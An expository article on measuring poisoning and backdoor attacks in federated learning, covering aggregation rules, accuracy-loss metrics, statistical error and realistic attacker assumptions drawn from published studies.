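# Measuring attacks on federated learning: accuracy loss and stealth

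## Federated learning, malicious updates and the two things to measure

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A server holds the shared model, or global model. Each participant, or client, which may be a phone, hospital or bank, trains the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and gave it its standard form in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with the text and photographs on people's phones in mind. According to *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), Google has used federated learning to predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard, Apple to personalise Siri, and WeBank to produce credit ratings for small firms.

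The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check how a client computed its update. An attacker who controls some of the clients can therefore send updates that corrupt the global model. Researchers often call these clients "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way. They usually report the harm as a fall in global accuracy, the share of examples in a common test set that the global model classifies correctly. This measure does not show whether the server could have detected and discarded the malicious updates.

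### One training round

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds of them. At the start of a round the server draws a random sample of clients and sends them the current global model. Write that model as a vector $w$, a list of its parameters. Client $i$ starts from $w$, trains on its own examples and arrives at slightly different parameters $w_i$. It then returns its update, the difference between the two:

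$$g_i = w_i - w$$

McMahan and colleagues trained a network with 1,663,370 parameters to read handwritten digits. An update to that network is a vector of 1,663,370 numbers. Cao, Fang and colleagues point out in *FLTrust* (2020) that an attacker can tamper with both the direction and the length of an update.

The server combines the updates of the round into one change by means of an aggregation rule. The ordinary rule is an average that gives each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples. If client $i$ holds $D_i$ examples and the $n$ clients in the round hold $D$ between them, the average is

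$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D_i}{D}\, g_i$$

The server then updates the global model, $w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a step size the server chooses, and the next round begins.

Two versions of the method differ in how much training a client does per round. In FedSGD, each client takes a single step of gradient descent, changing the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on its own data. In FedAvg, each client takes many such steps before sending back its result. McMahan and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 100 clients with 500 training images each. Under FedAvg, a client went through its images five times per round in batches of 50, for a total of 50 steps. FedAvg reached 80 per cent accuracy after 280 rounds, while FedSGD needed 3,750.

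The difference between FedSGD and FedAvg matters when telling malicious updates from honest ones. A FedSGD update reflects one gradient, while a FedAvg update is the sum of a series of steps, each starting where the last one ended, so clients with different data can drift further apart before the server receives their updates. Most of the attacks on updates that Zhang and colleagues tabulate assume FedSGD, but one, by Fang and colleagues, assumes FedAvg. Results obtained under one version need to be tested again under the other.

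### Aggregation rules

Averaging lets a single client control the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious client that knows the other updates can make any weighted sum equal any vector it chooses. With $n$ equally weighted clients and a desired result $U$, the malicious client sends $nU$ minus the sum of everyone else's updates.

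Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. Nine honest clients each send +1. The tenth wants the average to be −1, so it sends −19, because (9 − 19)/10 = −1. The model then moves as far as it should have, but in the opposite direction. However, −19 is easy to pick out from a list of ones, and robust aggregation rules use this by discarding, shrinking or outvoting updates that look abnormal.

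Norm bounding is the simplest defense. The server sets a maximum length $M$, scales down any longer update by replacing $g_i$ with $g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / M)$, and then averages as usual. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) justifies the rule by noting that attackers who boost their updates tend to send long ones. The paper also assumes the attacker knows $M$, so the rule limits a malicious update's effect but doesn't necessarily expose it.

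Two other rules work on one parameter at a time, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the standard definitions in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values the clients sent for a parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it drops the same fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values, then averages the rest. The number of values dropped at each end should be at least the number of malicious clients.

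Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, works on whole updates. If at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the server scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, then adopts the single update with the lowest score. If the score counted every update, several malicious clients could send remote vectors that drag the overall mean far away, and an accomplice could then send that mean and have it selected. Blanchard and colleagues prove a guarantee for Krum that holds when $2f + 2 < n$ and the honest updates do not scatter too widely around the true gradient.

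Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest, which can greatly reduce accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists the accuracy of several rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differ: 86.6 per cent for plain averaging, 46.9 for Krum, and 86.2 for Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates. The name Multi-Krum is used for two procedures. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average of the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so Krum is the case $m = 1$. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, the server repeatedly picks one update by Krum, sets it aside, and runs Krum again on the rest. The scores can change after each removal, so the two versions may keep different updates.

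In FLTrust, a rule by Cao, Fang and colleagues, the server collects a small clean dataset of its own, perhaps 100 examples, and computes an update from it as a client would. This gives the server a reference that clients can't alter. The server then computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and its own, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. A client with a negative similarity gets weight zero, and every other client gets its similarity as its weight. Before averaging, the server also rescales each client's update to the length of the server's update, which stretches short updates and shrinks long ones.

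All of these rules reduce the effect of the crude attack above. The median returns +1, and so do the trimmed mean with one value cut at each end, Krum with $f = 1$, and Multi-Krum with $m = 9$. Norm bounding with $M = 2$ turns −19 into −2, which leaves an average of 0.7. FLTrust gives the malicious client no weight if the server's own update is +1, so the result is again +1.

In practice, honest updates never agree this closely, and a careful attacker exploits their differences. Bareilles and colleagues, who also give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, measure the squared distance between a rule's output and the mean of the honest updates, divided by the variance of the honest updates. No rule can bring the worst-case value of this ratio below $f/(n - 2f)$, which is one third when two of ten clients are malicious. An attacker can therefore shift the output to some extent under any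 rule, and can shift it further when honest clients differ more. Yin and colleagues note that malicious messages with only moderate values are hard to detect and can still cause a significant loss of performance.

### Untargeted attacks and backdoor attacks

An untargeted attack aims to make the global model worse on inputs in general. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines the attack's goal as lowering the global model's test accuracy, and compares it to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service useless to everybody. Accuracy is therefore the natural measure. The simplest score is the accuracy of a clean run, which uses the same settings but has no attacker, minus the accuracy under attack.

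Cao, Fang and colleagues tested an attack tailored to Krum on a handwritten-digit model. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 90 to 10 per cent, about what random guessing among ten digits would achieve.

Attackers usually construct an update by optimising a proxy for accuracy loss. Fang and colleagues, whose attack framework produced the Krum attack, look for malicious updates that push the aggregated update as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead maximise the distance between the aggregate with malicious updates and the aggregate without them. Both proxies are computed in each round, but an evaluator has to test the trained model to measure the damage, because an attack may move the parameters a long way and reduce accuracy only slightly.

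A backdoor attack has a narrower aim. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of a picture, and wants the model to give a particular wrong answer whenever the trigger appears and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally. In an example from the FLCert paper, the global model learns to label cars with certain stripes as birds. Some targeted attacks use no trigger. They change the model's answers to a few particular inputs and leave its other answers unchanged.

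In the scaling attack, one common version described by Cao, Fang and colleagues, malicious clients add pictures with the trigger and the false label to their training data and train on the mixture. Averaging with honest updates would dilute the result, so they multiply their updates by a factor much larger than one before sending them. This makes the updates long, which norm bounding is meant to catch. In a variant that Zhang and colleagues call model replacement, the attacker anticipates such checks by adding a penalty during local training for updates that look anomalous, such as those that point in an unusual direction. A weight in the formula sets how much backdoor performance to give up for a better disguise.

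The usual measure of a backdoor's effect is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Global accuracy cannot replace it, because an ordinary test set contains few or no such inputs.

### The double role of global accuracy

Global accuracy means different things for untargeted and backdoor attacks. Suppose a model reaches 85 per cent accuracy in a clean run and still reaches 85 per cent with malicious clients in the system. An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy, so this result means it failed. A backdoor attack could have succeeded completely with the same result, because the attacker tries to preserve overall accuracy, knowing that a sudden drop would invite an inspection. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) counts targeted attacks as harder to defend against because they may not reduce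 performance on clean data.

An untargeted attack that causes a large fall in accuracy will probably be noticed, but one that causes a smaller fall may not be. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a system that would reach 85 per cent accuracy without interference, but reaches only 78 to 82 per cent under an untargeted attack. A researcher can see the gap, having run the training both with and without the attack. The company that operates the system has only the attacked run and no reliable benchmark for its own application, so it may conclude that 78 or 82 per cent is the best that the task allows. Such a loss is large enough to matter commercially, and Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a rival provider might cause it on purpose.

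A model's accuracy therefore does not show whether the model is sound or whether anyone attacked it. The server can also examine the updates it receives each round, comparing them with one another or with an update of its own. An update like the −19 above would stand out in any such comparison, whatever its effect on the model, but a very harmful update that lies among the honest ones might not. Because the final model's accuracy does not show whether an update would stand out, an evaluator has to assess separately how much damage an attack did and whether anyone would have noticed it.

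## Computing the accuracy loss

Accuracy loss is global accuracy in a clean run minus global accuracy under attack:

$$L = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}$$

Accuracy loss is measured in percentage points, and many papers call it "attack impact". A training run produces a new accuracy after every round, so an evaluator has to reduce each run to one number before subtracting. Researchers do this in different ways. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and noted that the field has no guidelines for evaluating defences.

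### One number per run

Shejwalkar and colleagues take each run's highest accuracy in any round and subtract the attacked run's figure from the clean run's. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) instead average each run's accuracy over the last 10 per cent of rounds before subtracting. The malicious clients in their attack, also called XFED, never communicate with one another.

Gong, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *AGRAMPLIFIER*, compare the two runs round by round. AGRAMPLIFIER is an addition to existing aggregation rules that exaggerates the differences between updates before the server checks them. Let $d_r$ be the gap in round $r$, clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy. The loss over a monitoring period from round $s$ to round $e$ is

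$$L_{\text{period}} = \frac{d_s + d_{s+1} + \cdots + d_e}{e - s}$$

In their experiments the attack began at round 50 of 200, and they recorded accuracy every ten rounds.

*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) reports only the attacked accuracy. Its attack uses fake clients to move the global model towards a poor model the attacker has chosen. Attacked accuracy is enough to rank attacks on the same system, because they all share the same clean accuracy. It does not allow comparisons between datasets or defences, because an attacked accuracy of 70 per cent could mean a loss of 2 points in one system and 20 in another.

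In a more recent paper, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a measure as part of a test framework called TFLlib. They compute the accuracy gap between the clean and attacked runs in each of the last 10 per cent of rounds, then report the mean and variability of those gaps. The mean is the same number that Mouri and colleagues would obtain from the same rounds, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. The new part is the variability, which Chen and colleagues call a variance. However, their formula for the matching backdoor measure takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation, measured in percentage points. They publish results only for backdoor attacks, and the version for untargeted attacks remains a proposal.

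Both formulas add up one more round than they divide by, so anyone who reuses them should check the divisor. With 200 rounds, the TFLlib formula adds 21 values and divides by 20, which turns a constant gap of 10 points into 10.5.

An invented example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose an evaluator tests a clean run and an attacked run at five evenly spaced checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
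|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 60 | 70 | 78 | 81 | 82 |
| Attacked accuracy (%) | 58 | 66 | 70 | 52 | 45 |
| Gap (points) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 29 | 37 |

The same two runs then give four different losses, each of which answers a different question:

| Method | Calculation | Loss (points) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best round | 82 − 70 | 12 | How much worse is the best model the server could have kept? |
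| Final round | 82 − 45 | 37 | How much worse is the model that training ends with? |
| Last two checkpoints | 81.5 − 48.5 | 33 | How much worse is the model late in training, allowing for fluctuation? |
| Average of all five | 80 / 5 | 16 | How much accuracy did the attack cost over the whole period? |

The best-round figure assumes that the server saved the model at checkpoint 3 and later restored it, which requires a labelled test set that the attacker cannot influence. The figure also ignores everything after the peak. The loss would still be 12 points if the attacked model had fallen to 10 per cent at checkpoint 5. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran training for 5,000 rounds to test whether a slow attack would eventually wear down a defence. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean withstood the attack, and norm bounding lost less than 5 per cent. Such a test needs the whole accuracy curve, because the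 best accuracy so far cannot fall as a run gets longer.

Cao and Gong argue that the end of training matters because security concerns the worst case, and a malicious client can do substantial damage if the server happens to select it in one of the last rounds. The final-round loss includes such damage, but it also depends heavily on which clients the server selected in that round, so repeating the experiment may give a quite different figure. Averaging the last few rounds reduces this dependence, and the standard deviation shows how much is left. In the example, the last two gaps are 29 and 37, so the TFLlib method gives a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 4.

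Of the four measures, only the average over a whole period captures temporary harm. Gong and colleagues describe a "negative pulse", a sudden fall in accuracy soon after an attack begins. If the model later recovers, the fall raises the average loss but doesn't change the final figures. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports a small example under a backdoor attack, where final accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of the clean run but in one setting had dipped by 1.8 points earlier. However, the average depends on where the period starts. If an attack lowers accuracy by a constant 20 points from round 50 to round 200, the average loss is 20 points over those rounds but 15 over the full run.

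The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a second attack on the same system gives accuracies of 50, 55, 60, 64 and 65. Its best-round loss is 17 points, against 12 for the first attack, so it looks more harmful. Its final-round loss is also 17, against 37 for the first, so by that measure it is much less harmful. For a system that puts the model into use when training ends, the mean loss over the last tenth of rounds is the most sensible main figure. The best-round loss is worth reporting beside it, because a large difference between them suggests that accuracy collapsed late in training.

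### The clean run and the cost of the defence

The clean run should use the same model, data, number of rounds and aggregation rule as the attacked run. The evaluator also has to decide what the malicious clients do in the clean run. For attacks that take over real clients, Mouri and colleagues let those clients behave honestly. For attacks that add fake clients, they leave the fake clients out. The two kinds of loss therefore differ slightly, because the loss from taking over real clients includes the effect of losing their honest data as well as the effect of the malicious updates. An extra run in which the compromised clients are absent would separate these effects.

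The aggregation rule matters more, because a robust rule can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Gong and colleagues use the word "fidelity" for the absence of such a cost: without malicious updates, a rule should come close to the accuracy of plain averaging. To separate the cost of a defence from the harm of an attack, an evaluator needs four runs:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | $P$ | $P'$ |
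| Defence | $D$ | $D'$ |

The harm of the attack is $P - P'$ without the defence and $D - D'$ with it. The cost of the defence is $P - D$. The total shortfall, compared with an undefended system that nobody attacks, is

$$P - D' = (P - D) + (D - D')$$

The difference $D' - P'$ shows whether the defence was worth having under this attack.

Reporting only $D - D'$ can make a poor defence look good. In the CIFAR-10 figures from Shejwalkar and colleagues, Krum lowers accuracy by 39.7 points before any attack, from 86.6 per cent with averaging to 46.9. If an attack then lowered averaging to 66.6 per cent and Krum to 44.9, the accuracy loss would be 20 points for averaging and 2 for Krum, so Krum would appear ten times as robust. Yet the undefended model would still be 21.7 points more accurate under attack than the defended one.

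Krum is an extreme case, but the accuracy loss also varies widely among the other rules. The table compares clean CIFAR-10 accuracies from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who used 1,000 clients with differing data, and Mouri and colleagues, who used 50 clients with similar data. Two of the rules have not yet been described. In ensemble voting, several global models vote on each input. In sign voting, the server uses only whether each client's update would raise or lower a parameter, and follows the majority.

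| Aggregation rule | 1,000 clients, differing data (%) | 50 clients, similar data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| Norm bounding | 86.6 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 80.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 | 81.6 |
| Median | 84.2 | 82.4 |
| FLTrust | – | 80.2 |
| Ensemble voting | 74.2 | – |
| Krum | 46.9 | – |
| Sign voting | 35.1 | – |

Trimmed mean does not reduce accuracy in the first column but reduces it by about 6 points in the second. The two groups used different numbers of clients, divided the data differently and probably summarised their runs differently, so we cannot tell from these figures which difference is responsible. Because a defence's effect on accuracy can vary this much, an evaluator has to measure it in the system under test rather than rely on a figure from another paper.

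Cao and Gong combined trimmed mean with norm bounding on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, and varied the maximum length of an update. With no maximum and no attack, the model reached 85 per cent accuracy. Under attack it reached at most 68 per cent, with the maximum set at about 100. They report a loss of 17 points, which is a total shortfall because the clean figure comes from the run without a maximum. Setting the maximum below 100 narrowed the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, $D - D'$, because the server shrank the malicious updates further. But it also shrank more of the honest updates, and clean accuracy fell well below 85 per cent. Choosing the maximum with the smallest $D - D'$ would therefore have meant choosing one that seriously reduces accuracy even without an attack.

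It is not always clear which clean run a published loss is measured against. AGRAMPLIFIER defines the clean figure as the accuracy without attack but does not specify the aggregation rule. For one optimised attack on CIFAR-10, Gong and colleagues list a loss of 0.12 points with no defence and 1.96 points with FLTrust. If the clean run used plain averaging, most of the 1.96 points may be accuracy that FLTrust loses even without an attack. If the clean run used FLTrust, the attack did more harm with the defence than without it. Reporting accuracy with and without the attack, both for plain averaging and for the defence, removes the ambiguity.

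### Chance level and scaled loss

A model that guesses among ten equally common classes is right 10 per cent of the time. Once an attack has pushed accuracy down to that level, the accuracy loss stops growing. Mouri and colleagues ran several attacks against plain averaging on CIFAR-10, where the clean accuracy was 86.54 per cent. Three of them, MPAF and two versions of XFED, produced the same loss of 76.54 points, which leaves 10 per cent. These three attacks may still differ in strength. An evaluator could test this by weakening all of them, for instance by giving each one fewer clients, and seeing which still reach chance level.

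Chance level is 50 per cent for a task with two equally common classes and 1 per cent for one with a hundred. If the classes are unequal in size, the better reference is the share of the most common class, which is the accuracy a model would get by always giving that answer. Accuracy can fall below chance, but only if the model has learned to give wrong answers more often than random guessing would.

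Because the largest possible loss varies, a comparison between tasks needs a scaled loss:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A fall in accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent is a loss of 30 points on any task. With two classes, where random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, this is 75 per cent of the loss that would reduce the model to guessing. With ten classes, where guessing gives 10 per cent, it is 37.5 per cent.

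*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) scales differently, dividing the fall in accuracy by the clean accuracy of the best global model. It calls the result "attack impact", the name other papers give to the plain difference, so a fall from 82 to 70 per cent is an attack impact of 12 points in one paper and 14.6 per cent in another. Dividing by clean accuracy also ignores chance level. A ten-class model that falls from 86.54 per cent to guessing scores 88 per cent on this measure, and a Krum model that falls from 46.9 per cent to guessing scores 79 per cent, although both models are equally useless. The formula with chance level gives 100 per cent for both.

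However the accuracy loss is scaled, it doesn't show whether the model was already poor before the attack, so the clean accuracy has to be reported beside it. A poor model can also make a backdoor attack's success rate low. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of models that detect intrusions in network traffic, found a low attack success rate on one dataset even with plain averaging and no defence. It attributes this to a weak classifier rather than to robustness.

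### Random error

Accuracy loss is sometimes negative, meaning that the model scored slightly higher under attack than without it. Mouri and colleagues report losses of −0.81, −0.54 and −0.42 points for three attacks with one defence on a dataset for recognising physical activities. The attacks are unlikely to have improved the model, and random variation is the simplest explanation. If that is the cause, the loss of +0.39 points reported for another defence on the same dataset is not evidence of harm either.

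Part of the variation comes from the test set, which is only a sample of the inputs that the model might meet. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independently drawn examples, the standard error of that accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80 per cent accuracy on 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the true accuracy probably lies within about 0.8 points of the measured one. Decimal places can suggest more precision than this. For example, *Federated Art Chase* reports an accuracy of 96.48 per cent on 5,000 test images. One image changes the accuracy by 0.02 points, but the standard error is about 0.26 points, or thirteen images.

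For the difference between two models, it helps to test both on the same examples and record which ones each gets right. Let $b$ be the share of examples that only the clean model classifies correctly, and $c$ the share that only the attacked model does. The accuracy loss is $b - c$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the clean model scores 80 per cent and the attacked model 78. Only the clean model is right on 3 per cent of the examples ($b$), and only the attacked model is right on 1 per cent ($c$). If both models are tested on the same 10,000 examples, the standard error of the 2-point loss is 0.2 points. With two separate test sets of that size, it would be almost 0.6 points, and the loss would be much harder to tell from a loss of 1 point. A shared test set gives the smaller error because examples that both models get right, or both get wrong,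 add nothing to the measured loss.

Training is also random. The initial parameters, the division of data among clients and the selection of clients in each round depend on a random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Cao and Gong repeat each attack with 20 seeds and report the average. *ShadowFPT* (2026), a paper on a backdoor attack, gives no error bars or significance tests over repeated seeds and lists this as a limitation.

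*When Does Trust Help?* shows how much a few extra seeds can change a result. A pilot with three seeds suggested a large and statistically significant difference between defences on one dataset, but with six seeds the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.20). In another comparison, going from three seeds to six raised the measured attack success rate against one defence from 36 to 48 per cent. These results are for backdoor attacks, but accuracy loss depends on the same random choices.

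Pairing the clean and attacked runs by seed also helps here. Runs that share a seed start from the same model, divide the data in the same way and can select the same clients, so much of the random variation affects both. The evaluator computes one accuracy loss per seed and averages them. Suppose five seeds give losses of 3, 5, 2, 6 and 4 points. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the standard error is $1.6/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.7 points. With so few seeds, a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean, from roughly 2 to 6 points. The attack probably does harm, but the evaluator could not conclude that it does more harm than another attack with a mean loss of 3.

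Running more seeds does not reduce the error that comes from the test set, because every run is scored on the same examples. Twenty seeds on a test set of 500 images give a precise estimate of accuracy on those images. As an estimate of accuracy on other images, one model's score of 80 per cent still has a standard error of 1.8 points.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a loss. *FedNIA* (2025) compares defences with the Friedman test, which uses only how the methods rank in each trial, and reports p-values between about 0.002 and 0.00006. A defence that ranked first in every trial by 0.1 percentage points could pass such a test as easily as one that led by 20 points. A paper that reports a p-value should therefore also report the loss in percentage points and its interval.

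## Choosing realistic test conditions

The same attack can cause a negligible accuracy loss in one test setup and a severe loss in another. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, ran one attack against the trimmed mean defence on several datasets, with 20 per cent of the clients malicious. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 96.7 per cent (another passage of the paper puts the loss below 1 per cent). On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters sorted by writer, it fell from 82 to 65 per cent, and on CIFAR-10 from 82 to 50. A test on MNIST alone would make trimmed mean look like a nearly complete defence, even though it appears to fail on CIFAR-10.

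### How often the attacker takes part

Federated systems come in two main kinds. In a cross-device system, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or other small devices, and the server draws a small sample of them for each round. In a cross-silo system, the clients are up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. Sampling therefore limits the attacker only in cross-device systems.

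Suppose that a share $m$ of all clients is malicious and that the server draws $n$ clients at random from a large population. The probability that a round contains no malicious client is

$$(1 - m)^n$$

With 50 clients per round, this gives:

| Share of malicious clients | Probability of a round with none | Average number of malicious clients per round | Expected rounds with at least one, out of 500 |
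|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 0.05 | 24 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 0.5 | 197 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5 | 497 |
| 20% | 0.001% | 10 | 500 |

If the attacker controls 0.1 per cent of clients, honest clients have about 20 rounds on average to repair the model between malicious updates. At 10 per cent, the attacker acts in almost every round and supplies about five of the 50 updates. The first test mainly shows whether the model recovers from isolated malicious updates, and the second whether the aggregation rule can withstand them in almost every round.

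The number of clients per round matters too. If 20 per cent of clients are malicious and the server draws only ten, malicious clients make up at least half of the sample in about 3 per cent of rounds, or 16 rounds out of 500. No robust rule can guarantee a good result in those rounds. With 50 clients per round, such a sample almost never occurs. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients per round with 1 per cent of clients malicious, and saw no noticeable effect except for attacks on plain averaging. At that share, however, malicious clients are very unlikely to make up half of a sample.

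### Tests with few malicious clients

Earlier studies of untargeted attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, used all of them in every round and made 20 to 50 per cent of them malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues changed expectations for such tests by using much smaller shares of malicious clients in much larger systems. They point out that Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 per cent of its clients would control 250 million phones. They estimate that buying the phones would cost about $25 each, or more than $6 billion in total. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware software and rewrite the malicious code whenever the app changed. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords.

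They set separate limits for two kinds of attack. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the client and writes the update directly. They consider up to 0.01 per cent of clients realistic for this, which would still be 100,000 Gboard phones. In data poisoning, the attacker can change only the client's training data, for example by mislabelling pictures, and the client then computes its update as usual. This requires less access to the device, so they allow up to 0.1 per cent. Both limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not counts of hacked devices.

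The experiments covered three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 34,000 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Purchase | Shopping records, 100 classes | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested existing attacks and stronger ones of their own. Their model-poisoning attack trains the global model to make more errors, then searches for how to scale the resulting update so that it moves the aggregate furthest under the defence. Their data-poisoning attack adjusts the amount of mislabelled data to suit the defence, because Multi-Krum discards most updates from clients with much more mislabelled data than the average client holds.

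With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, no attack using a realistic share of malicious clients reduced accuracy by more than about 1 point on any of the datasets. Most losses stayed below 1 point even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious. Only norm bounding lost accuracy in the 5,000-round run, which used model poisoning with 0.1 per cent of clients malicious, ten times the share considered realistic. The rules differed more at 10 per cent. On FEMNIST, trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding at that share, although the theoretical guarantee for trimmed mean covers shares of up to 25 per cent.

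The results for plain averaging are less reassuring. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning at 0.1 per cent lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent, and model poisoning at 0.01 per cent lowered it to 82.9 per cent. On Purchase, the introduction reports a fall from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent under model poisoning, but the appendix lists the clean accuracy as 81.2 per cent. On FEMNIST, the loss from model poisoning is 10 points in the introduction but about 2 in the results section, so neither figure is reliable.

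They also score each run by its best round, which can hide a successful attack. Against plain averaging, their attack multiplies the malicious update by an enormous number, such as $10^{20}$, and they note that a single malicious client then stops all further learning. The server selected a client 25,000 times in each CIFAR-10 run, so even at a malicious share of 0.01 per cent, the probability that it never selected a malicious one is only about 8 per cent. (This share of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the simulation presumably drew malicious clients at that rate instead of fixing which clients were malicious.) Yet under best-round scoring, a model that reached 83 per cent accuracy before the attack destroyed it would count as a loss of less than 4 points. The final-round loss would show whether the model survived or the attack merely came late. For the robust rules, the accuracy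 curves of the 5,000-round run largely settle this question.

Real systems often use plain averaging, so its weakness against malicious updates matters in practice. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms and simulators for federated learning, 11 of which offer no security guarantee against such updates. A realistic test should therefore include plain averaging as well as the robust rules.

Cross-silo systems have too few clients for a very small share of attackers to be realistic. In a group of 20 hospitals, one malicious hospital is 5 per cent of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in cross-silo systems, because contracts bind the organisations and professionals maintain their software. They therefore tested only data poisoning, which had a negligible effect even with plain averaging. But Khan and colleagues, two of whom also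 worked on that study, argued in 2023 that many small and medium-sized systems rely on freely available software, and that an attacker on the network could tamper with their messages.

### Fake clients and attack schedules

Cao and Gong accept that hacking a large share of real phones would cost too much, but argue that an attacker can create fake clients instead. Android emulators, programs that imitate a phone, can run many clients on one computer. The attacker fully controls these clients and doesn't have to evade anti-malware software. With 10 per cent fake clients, Cao and Gong's attack lowered the accuracy of a Purchase model by 32 per cent under the trimmed mean rule. In the tests with small shares of malicious clients, models using that rule lost at most about 1 point of accuracy.

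Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the service keeps fake accounts out, arguing that a provider with millions of them should improve its checks on devices before it uses federated learning. The realistic share of malicious clients therefore depends on how the server admits clients and on the size of the system. To make up 10 per cent of all clients, an attacker would need about 1,100 fake clients in a system with 10,000 real ones, but about 111 million in a system the size of Gboard. An evaluator should test shares of 10 per cent or more if anyone can register a client, but shares of 0.1 per cent and below are more informative if the server reliably verifies each device.

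Chen and colleagues also criticise the many studies that put a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, because a real server would select clients at random. They calculate that, in a system with 100 clients and ten selected per round, an attacker must control 71 clients to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least four into a round. This figure treats the ten selections as independent. If the server never picks the same client twice in a round, the attacker still needs 69.

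They also object to attacks that need several consecutive rounds. If each client has a 10 per cent chance of selection, a particular client has a 0.001 per cent chance of taking part in five given consecutive rounds. However, the attacker doesn't need the same client each time. With ten malicious clients out of 100, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is 67 per cent, and the chance of five such rounds in a row is about 13 per cent. Over hundreds of rounds, such a run is almost certain. An evaluator can avoid both errors by drawing clients at random in every round and letting the attack run whenever a malicious client is selected.

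Some attacks also require the honest clients' updates from the current round. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, partly because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the deadline for its own update. In their tests, malicious clients can see only one another's updates. They recommend making 1 to 10 per cent of clients malicious, which is at least 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. Because recommendations differ this much, a paper that describes its share of malicious clients as "realistic" should state the percentage.

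Their results only partly support the criticism. Several backdoor attacks became weaker or less stable under their practical conditions, but others still succeeded on image and text datasets. TFLlib also implements untargeted attacks, but the current version omits those results because they are incomplete.

### Common weaknesses in tests of defences

In 2023, Khan and colleagues reviewed four experimental choices in 50 papers on defences. They extended the review to six choices in 2025. Because the second review builds on the first, the similar frequencies in the two are not independent evidence.

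| Weakness | Share of the 50 papers in the 2025 review |
|---|---|
| Reliance on MNIST, a very easy dataset | about 30% |
| Similar data on every client | about 50% |
| FedSGD instead of the faster FedAvg | about 40% |
| No cross-device test | 76% |
| Only simple attacks | about 40% |
| No separate accuracy for individual clients | 96% |

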